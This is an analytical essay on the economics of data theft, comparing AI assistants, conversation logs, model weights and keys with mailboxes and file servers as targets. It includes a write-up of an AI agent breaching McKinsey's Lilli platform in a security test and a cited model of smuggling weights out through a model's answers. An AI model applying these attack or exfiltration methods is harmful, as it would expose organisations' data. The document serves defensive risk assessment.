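Known cases are a poor sample of what spies do. The public hears about a theft when something exposes it, such as the use of a stolen key, a ransom demand or a burst of strange activity. Meyers told Kapko that human hackers typically typed up to 40 commands an hour, while Vapor Panda with Artex could exceed 1,500. A campaign like that is easier to notice than one person who copies a conversation log and leaves. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent large, noisy campaigns relative to quiet thefts from a single AI company.

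Victims often keep quiet as well. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public found out only in July 2024, from the *New York Times*. The company had decided not to announce the breach because the hacker had taken no customer information and seemed to have no ties to a foreign government.

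That decision was probably not unusual. Breach-reporting laws mostly protect people whose personal data is stolen. A company that loses only research or model weights may have no duty to tell the public, and admitting the loss could frighten investors. Public records of theft are therefore probably more complete for customer databases than for research or model weights.

Even when a theft becomes public, it may be unclear who was behind it. The use of Artex, as in the breach of the CIA and ODNI network, proves little about who the attacker was, because people had copied its code more than 12,000 times by 8 October. Wiz found only an overlap between Storm-0940 and the attacks on software vendors. Security companies also give the same hackers different names. Vapor Panda, for example, overlaps with a group that Trend Micro calls Earth Estries, so someone who adds up reports from several companies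 could count one campaign twice.

Most of the numbers come from companies that sell protection. They may be accurate, but these companies see mainly their own customers' computers and decide what to count. CrowdStrike confirmed Vapor Panda activity after a break-in at nine organisations. It also told Kapko that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140, had either a confirmed break-in or signs of one that CrowdStrike accepted with moderate confidence. Kapko's headline used the larger number, which is more than 15 times the smaller.

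Counts of "AI attacks" can also mix attacks that use AI with attacks on AI. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. It counted these attacks because the attackers used AI, so the figures don't show whether any of the victims had an AI system.

Telling whether attackers prefer AI systems requires knowing how often they succeed against them compared with other targets. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* provides part of this comparison. It covered 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% did not know whether they had had one. These incidents most often began with a supplier's application, interface or plug-in, so in some cases the AI product may have been only a way in.

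The 13% would be 78 of the 600 organisations. Suppose that 400 of the 600 had an AI system worth attacking. Thieves would then have got into about 20% of those systems. If all 600 had a mail server and thieves got into 180, the rate for mail servers would be 30%, higher than for AI systems. If thieves got into only 60, the rate would be 10%, lower than for AI systems. Even then, thieves might have got into AI systems more often because they were less well defended, not because thieves preferred what they held.

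## Is an AI system worth more to a thief than a database, a mailbox or a file server?

A spy can gain more from a company's AI assistant than from any single database, mailbox or file server connected to it, because one login can reach several of them and the spy can read in the assistant's log what people were trying to do. An extortionist usually does better with the file server, and a reseller of AI access wants keys, wherever they are stored. Reports of break-ins don't show whether thieves chose a target because they preferred it or because it was easy, so the alternative is to estimate what each theft would earn and cost.

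### A thief's sum

The estimate has one gain and four costs:

expected gain = chance of success × value of what is usable before it goes stale − costs of entry, carrying the data out, sorting it and being caught

The value of stolen data depends on the particular thief, and data can lose most of its value as it gets old. Most of the Anthropic login tokens in the batch that Okta analysed had already expired. The thief also has to weigh that value against the resources spent on breaking in, including every failed attempt on other targets, and against the risk of being caught. A criminal who is caught can go to prison, while an intelligence service is more likely to lose its access and reveal its methods.

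*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, uses the example of a thief who knows the name of somebody's dog. The name may occasionally get the thief into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. A theft can therefore be profitable in one case without being worth attempting in general.

Thieves who put effort into each victim have to pick valuable ones. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, that works only if a few victims hold most of the value and the thief can identify them. A thief can guess roughly what data a law firm holds from its name. But a random employee's conversation log could contain a merger plan or a year of requests to shorten emails, and the thief can't tell which before stealing it.

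Carrying data out costs little money but takes time, and the owner may notice. Brown and colleagues modelled this for a thief who smuggles weights out through a model's ordinary answers. If the owner has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, the chance of completing a *T*-day theft undetected is (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1%, a 200-day theft succeeds about 13% of the time. Brown and colleagues also compressed a small model about 16-fold with little loss of quality, though it needed further training afterwards. The same compression would shorten the theft to 12.5 days and raise the chance of success to about 88%.

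They also assumed that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. Documents and conversations are different, because a thief who loses access halfway through copying a log still has half the conversations.

### Seven targets compared

In the table, freshness means how recent the newest material is, and shelf life means how long a stolen copy stays useful. The entries are rough judgements. Sizes are for the hypothetical 5,000-person firm, where it has the item.

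| Target | Concentration | Context | Freshness | Size | Ease of resale | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A developer's main product in one set of files | None about users | Fixed when training ends | Often a terabyte or more | Hard; few buyers can run them | Months |
| Conversation log | All users' questions in one place | High; people explain what they want | Minutes | 28 gigabytes a year | Hard; no standard price | Days for travel plans, years for secrets |
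| Connected documents | Several stores behind one login | Medium to high; the assistant can link them | Same as the stores | Gigabytes to terabytes | Hard, except back to the owner | Months to years |
| Keys and sessions | One can open a whole account | None | Minutes to years | A line of text each | Easy | Until they expire or someone cancels them |
| Customer database | Every customer, in identical rows | Low | Hours | A few gigabytes | Easy in bulk | Weeks for cards, years for names |
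| Mailbox | One person's dealings | High; both sides, with names and dates | Minutes | Several gigabytes | Hard, except as a login | Days to years |
| File server | Whole departments' work | Medium; finished documents, few reasons | Hours to years | Terabytes | Hard, except back to the owner | Months to years |

Of the three, a mailbox is the closest in value to an AI system's log. Both are recent and full of context, but mail records what people decided to tell each other, while a log can include a question that somebody was not ready to ask a colleague. Mail has the advantage of including other people's replies, and a customer's message accepting a price is better evidence of a deal than a prompt asking how to word the offer.

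Stolen goods are easy to resell when they come in identical units. A buyer can test a key in a second and knows what a card number is for. Conversations are harder to sell because nobody can price one without reading it, and a buyer who has already read it has no reason to pay.

### What criminals charge

SOCRadar's *Dark Web Price Index 2026* (2026) lists typical prices on criminal markets:

| Goods | Price |
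|---|---|
| Personal record, such as an address or phone number | $1–4 |
| US payment card with its security code | $5–50 |
| Data from one infected computer | $5–50 |
| Login for a bank account with a low balance | $200–500 |
| Complete medical record | $250–310 |
| Access to a company's network | Hundreds of dollars to six figures |

Stolen medical records sell for more than stolen cards, partly because a patient's history can't be replaced like a card can. Data from infected computers can sell for several times more in the first 48 hours than it does later, because its passwords and login sessions still work.

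These are asking prices, and the companies that collect them don't always agree. SOCRadar says prices for cheap data are flat or falling because there is so much of it, but NordVPN found that card prices doubled between 2023 and 2025 in most of the countries it compared. Even so, cards remain cheap. Payments Industry Intelligence's *Stolen payment cards become a low-cost commodity* describes a study of more than 28,000 listings that found a median price of about £9 for a British card and £30 for a fuller bundle of someone's identity details.

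Average prices for network access can be misleading. DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* (2026) explains that a few very expensive listings raised Rapid7's average across five forums from $2,726 in 2024 to $113,275 in 2025. Typical access still cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars.

Ransoms are far larger, but most victims of data theft don't pay. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) put the average payment in the second quarter of 2026 at $1.88 million and the median at $150,000. The average was so high largely because the Silent Ransom group had stolen legal records from prominent law firms. Some of its members walked into offices posing as IT staff. That is expensive and risky, but a law firm's files are obviously valuable and kept in one place.

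When criminals had stolen data without locking it, 15% of Coveware's clients paid. At the median payment of $150,000, a data theft would bring in an average of $22,500 per victim. This estimate is rough because the median also includes payments by victims whose files were locked.

Victims have good reason to refuse to pay for deletion. After an attack on the software company Klue in June 2026, someone reportedly paid to have the stolen customer records deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples of the data. Coveware also says that thieves often steal the same customer data from large companies more than once a year, and a company that has already been robbed this way is less likely to pay for another promise to delete the data.

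A thief can make money more directly from a mailbox, by using it to redirect a payment. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025) cites $2.77 billion in reported losses from business email fraud in 2024, compared with $813.55 million in ransomware payments. Some of these fraudsters only imitate an email address, so stolen mailboxes don't account for all of the $2.77 billion.

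The cost of a breach to its victim does not measure what the stolen data is worth to the thief. IBM (2026) put the average cost at $4.99 million across 602 organisations, but this includes investigation, repairs and lost customers, none of which earns the thief anything. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that recovery from a ransomware attack cost $1.7 million on average before any ransom. IBM's average is more than 200 times the $22,500 that a data thief might expect from each victim, though the ratio is only illustrative because the two figures come from different sets of victims.

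### The case for a premium

In March 2026 the security start-up CodeWall published the results of a test, including an unusually detailed inventory of a company's AI system. CodeWall had an AI agent attack Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey, without giving the agent a login. McKinsey says Lilli brings together more than 40 sources of knowledge. Within two hours the agent could read and change Lilli's whole database, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*.

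| What CodeWall said it could reach | Amount | Where a company without an assistant might keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | Nowhere, or partly in mail |
| Files | 728,000 | File server |
| Passages that Lilli searched | 3.68 million | File server, as whole documents |
| User accounts | 57,000 | Staff directory |
| Workspaces | 94,000 | Project folders |
| Instructions and settings for the models | 95 sets | Nowhere |
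| Individual employees' searches | No figure | A search log, if the company kept one |

A thief who wanted all this from a company without an assistant would have to break into several systems. Suppose the thief has a 20% chance of getting into each of three systems: the mail, the file server and the customer database. If those chances are independent, the thief has a 0.8% chance of getting into all three, compared with 20% for an equally well-defended assistant that reaches them all. Real chances are not independent, since a stolen work login often opens both mail and files, so the true advantage of attacking the assistant is much smaller. A thief who wants only the customer database gains nothing from access to the mail and the file server.

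The messages and searches are harder to find elsewhere. A client's file might record that a company bought a rival, while the consultants' questions could show which other rivals the company considered and what worried the consultants about the deal. CodeWall said that Lilli's users discussed mergers, clients' finances and strategy in messages stored as plain text.

The test is good evidence of what an assistant can accumulate, but some of the reported amounts are doubtful. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), an independent commentary, found the flaw credible but not the full extent of the claimed access. OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) counts 728,000 file names, not files, and its summary says the test compromised no client data. The *Financial Times* also described access to document names, according to FStech's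 *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack*. CodeWall itself wrote that the names were sensitive and came with download addresses, but this does not show that it opened the files.

The number of messages is also hard to reconcile with CodeWall's own statement that Lilli processed more than 500,000 prompts a month. If each prompt and its answer count as two messages, reaching 46.5 million at 500,000 prompts a month would take almost four years, but Lilli had launched only in 2023. Usage may have been well above 500,000 prompts a month, or the database may have counted other kinds of message. CodeWall sells this type of testing, so it benefits from a large total.

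CodeWall's founder told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of tokens. That figure excludes the cost of building the agent and of any attempts on other companies. If 99 such attempts failed for each one that worked, the tokens for a successful entry would cost $2,000, about as much as buying typical access from a broker. McKinsey fixed the flaw within a day, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*. The flaw was one of the oldest kinds in web software, so we can learn little from it about whether AI systems in general are easier to enter.

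An inference provider concentrates data even more because it has the prompts of many organisations. In TechRadar's *Here's why I'm preparing for an AI data breach*, an intelligence analyst at the password-software company LastPass compares AI companies with cloud providers, which states began to target more heavily in the late 2010s to get more from each break-in. The comparison is reasonable, though a cloud provider often has its customers' original records, while an AI company may have only the parts that people pasted into a prompt.

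### The case against

Criminal buyers mostly want standard goods. SOCRadar's price list has 18 entries, from streaming accounts to money laundering, but none for conversation logs. Part of the list comes from reports on 2024 and 2025, so a new trade could be missing. Still, a thief with a million stolen conversations has to find out whether anyone will buy them, whereas a thief with a medical database already knows what buyers will pay per record.

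Original documents are usually more useful to a thief than an AI assistant's summaries of them. An assistant can misread a contract or miss the amendment that changed the price. An extortionist also needs to prove the theft, and the signed contract does that better than a chatbot's account of it. A spy can use an assistant's answer to decide which document to take, but would be unwise to rely on the answer alone.

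Even the passages an assistant searches are worth less to a thief than the files they came from, because software has cut the documents into pieces, often without their layout, signatures or attached spreadsheets. A competitor would rather have the finished reports than the 3.68 million passages that CodeWall reported, though those passages could be very useful to a consultant with a question.

The most important objection is that a thief can now use AI to sort almost any stolen files. An assistant's ability to find the interesting document was a bigger advantage when thieves otherwise had to read everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that large models change attackers' economics more than their techniques. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) reached a similar view with a prototype that used a model to run an attack from start to finish for about $0.70, and expected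 such automation to make smaller victims worth extorting. The savings from automation don't depend on whether the files came from an AI system.

DarkOwl says that criminals charge a premium for data that AI has sorted by organisation or role, but gives no prices. The premium may not last if buyers can cheaply sort the data themselves.

### Ten million documents

Suppose the 5,000-person firm has ten million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a thief has copied them all from its file server. At 10 cents per million tokens, running all ten billion tokens through a model would cost $1,000.

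Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* gives ten cents per million tokens as the current rate for reading shorter prompts, with half off for work that can wait. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Meta's Muse Ember cost the same, while the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic cost $8 per million. The job would cost $80,000 with one of those, or $3,000 with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is priced at 30 cents. Having the model also write a 20-token label for each document would add only $100 at Haiku's output price of 50 cents per million.

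A person who spent a minute on each document would need about 167,000 hours, or 83 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year.

Cheap models make mistakes, and those mistakes matter more when few documents are worth stealing. Suppose 1,000 of the documents are worth stealing, and the model finds 950 of them but also wrongly picks one in every 1,000 of the rest. The thief ends up with about 11,000 documents, and more than nine in ten are useless. A person reading them at a minute each would need 183 hours. But the thief can use a cheap model first and a more expensive one on what is left. One of the $8 models could read all 11,000 for about $88.

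A thief who didn't want a commercial provider to see the stolen documents could use a downloaded model instead. Either way, sorting is now a small part of the total for a collection of this size.

The assistant still lets the thief sort the files before copying any out. If the original files average 500 kilobytes, ten million of them take up five terabytes. Copying them all at ten megabits per second, a slow rate that might attract less attention, would take 46 days. If the assistant helped the thief choose 200 documents, copying those would take 80 seconds. With a 1% chance of detection each day, the thief would have a 63% chance of finishing the large copy and would almost certainly finish the small one.

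File servers and mail programs also have search functions that let a thief take less data. An AI assistant is better at finding a document when the thief doesn't know its wording, but it should show only what the stolen account has permission to open. It may also record every question, which could help the firm notice the theft or work out later what the thief wanted.

The example of the same firm shows how much each part of the calculation matters to an extortionist. Suppose a login costs $2,000, sorting costs $1,000, and the extortionist counts the risk of being caught as another $1,000. The chance of getting the documents out is 40%, allowing for the time it takes. Each successful theft brings in an average of $22,500, as before.

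| Situation | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| As described | 40% × $22,500 − $4,000 = $5,000 |
| Sorting costs nothing | $6,000 |
| Conversations frighten more victims, so 20% pay instead of 15% | $8,000 |
| The assistant helps the thief take less, so the chance of success rises to 60% | $9,500 |
| The extortionist also locks the files, and 48% pay | $24,800 |

The 48% comes from Sophos (2026), which surveyed organisations whose data criminals had locked. Coveware's figure covers different victims, and locking files takes extra work and often fails. But the difference is so large that an extortionist would probably choose a file server the firm needs in order to work over a log it doesn't need. In February, Coveware (2026) expected extortionists to return to locking files for this reason.

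### A different order for each thief

The 5,000-person firm has no model weights to steal. The other six targets might rank as follows for three kinds of thief. "Connected documents" means whatever the thief can reach through the assistant with one employee's login.

| Rank | Spy | Extortionist | Reseller of AI access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Connected documents | File server | Keys and sessions |
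| 2 | Mailbox | Connected documents | Conversation log |
| 3 | Conversation log | Mailbox | File server |
| 4 | File server | Customer database | Connected documents |
| 5 | Customer database | Conversation log | Customer database |
| 6 | Keys and sessions | Keys and sessions | Mailbox |

Connected documents rank first for the spy because an executive's login to the assistant opens the executive's mail as well as files and customer records. The spy can also take a few documents and leave. If the firm checks the assistant's records carefully, the mailbox becomes the better choice. The log ranks third because it can reveal plans but may be full of gaps, and the spy will want documents to confirm what is in it. A spy interested in particular customers, such as exiled critics of a government, would rank the customer database much higher.

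The log's rank is least certain for the extortionist. No company is publicly known to have paid specifically to keep its AI conversations private, and the contents of logs vary too much for a standard demand. Still, a single damaging conversation could make the log more valuable than anything else the company stores. The customer database ranks below the mailbox because companies have become used to losing that kind of data, although a hospital's database would be an exception.

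The reseller needs a key that works and has a high spending limit. Logs rank second because programmers paste code and settings into prompts, and thieves have already searched stolen prompts for credentials. Ordinary software can recognise most keys by their format, so the reseller has little need for an assistant to find them and may prefer a raw copy of the file server. The database doesn't rank last because the thieves who broke into Drift found keys in customers' support requests.

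At a leading AI developer, a spy might most want the weights of an unreleased model, even though they would lose much of their value within months. An extortionist could threaten to publish them. A reseller would still want keys, because making money from the weights would require expensive machines.

### What the owner can change

An AI system's owner decides how long to keep logs, how much the assistant can access and how long keys stay valid, but has little control over the price of a stolen payment card or a spy's interest in a merger.

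The firm's employees have about 5.6 million exchanges a year with the assistant. A thief could find nearly 17 million if the firm keeps them for three years, but only about 460,000 if it keeps them for 30 days. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes another exposure in which an ordinary mistake did more damage because the company had logged every interaction. Deleting old conversations removes old secrets but leaves the newest ones, which may matter most to a spy. It also doesn't stop an intruder from copying prompts as they arrive. And the firm may need to keep some records for legal reasons or to investigate a theft.

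Permissions affect the value of each stolen login. If an employee can open two million documents but needs only 200,000, removing the unnecessary permissions cuts what a thief could reach through that account by 90%. The assistant might become less helpful, since it could no longer find a useful report from another department. These permissions protect only against a thief who goes through the assistant. CodeWall's agent reached the database behind Lilli, and to limit that kind of access a firm would also have to divide the storage, with separate access for legal files, customer records and conversations.

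The value of a stolen key is the easiest to work out. In the earlier example, a reseller earned $40 an hour from one. If the firm replaces its keys every 90 days and a thief steals one at a random time, the key has 45 days left on average. That is worth $43,200 to the reseller if nobody cancels the key and it has no spending cap. Daily replacement cuts the average time left to 12 hours and the value to $480, and hourly replacement cuts the value to $20.

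Short-lived keys can interrupt work if the software that replaces them fails. They help much less while a thief controls the computer that receives them.
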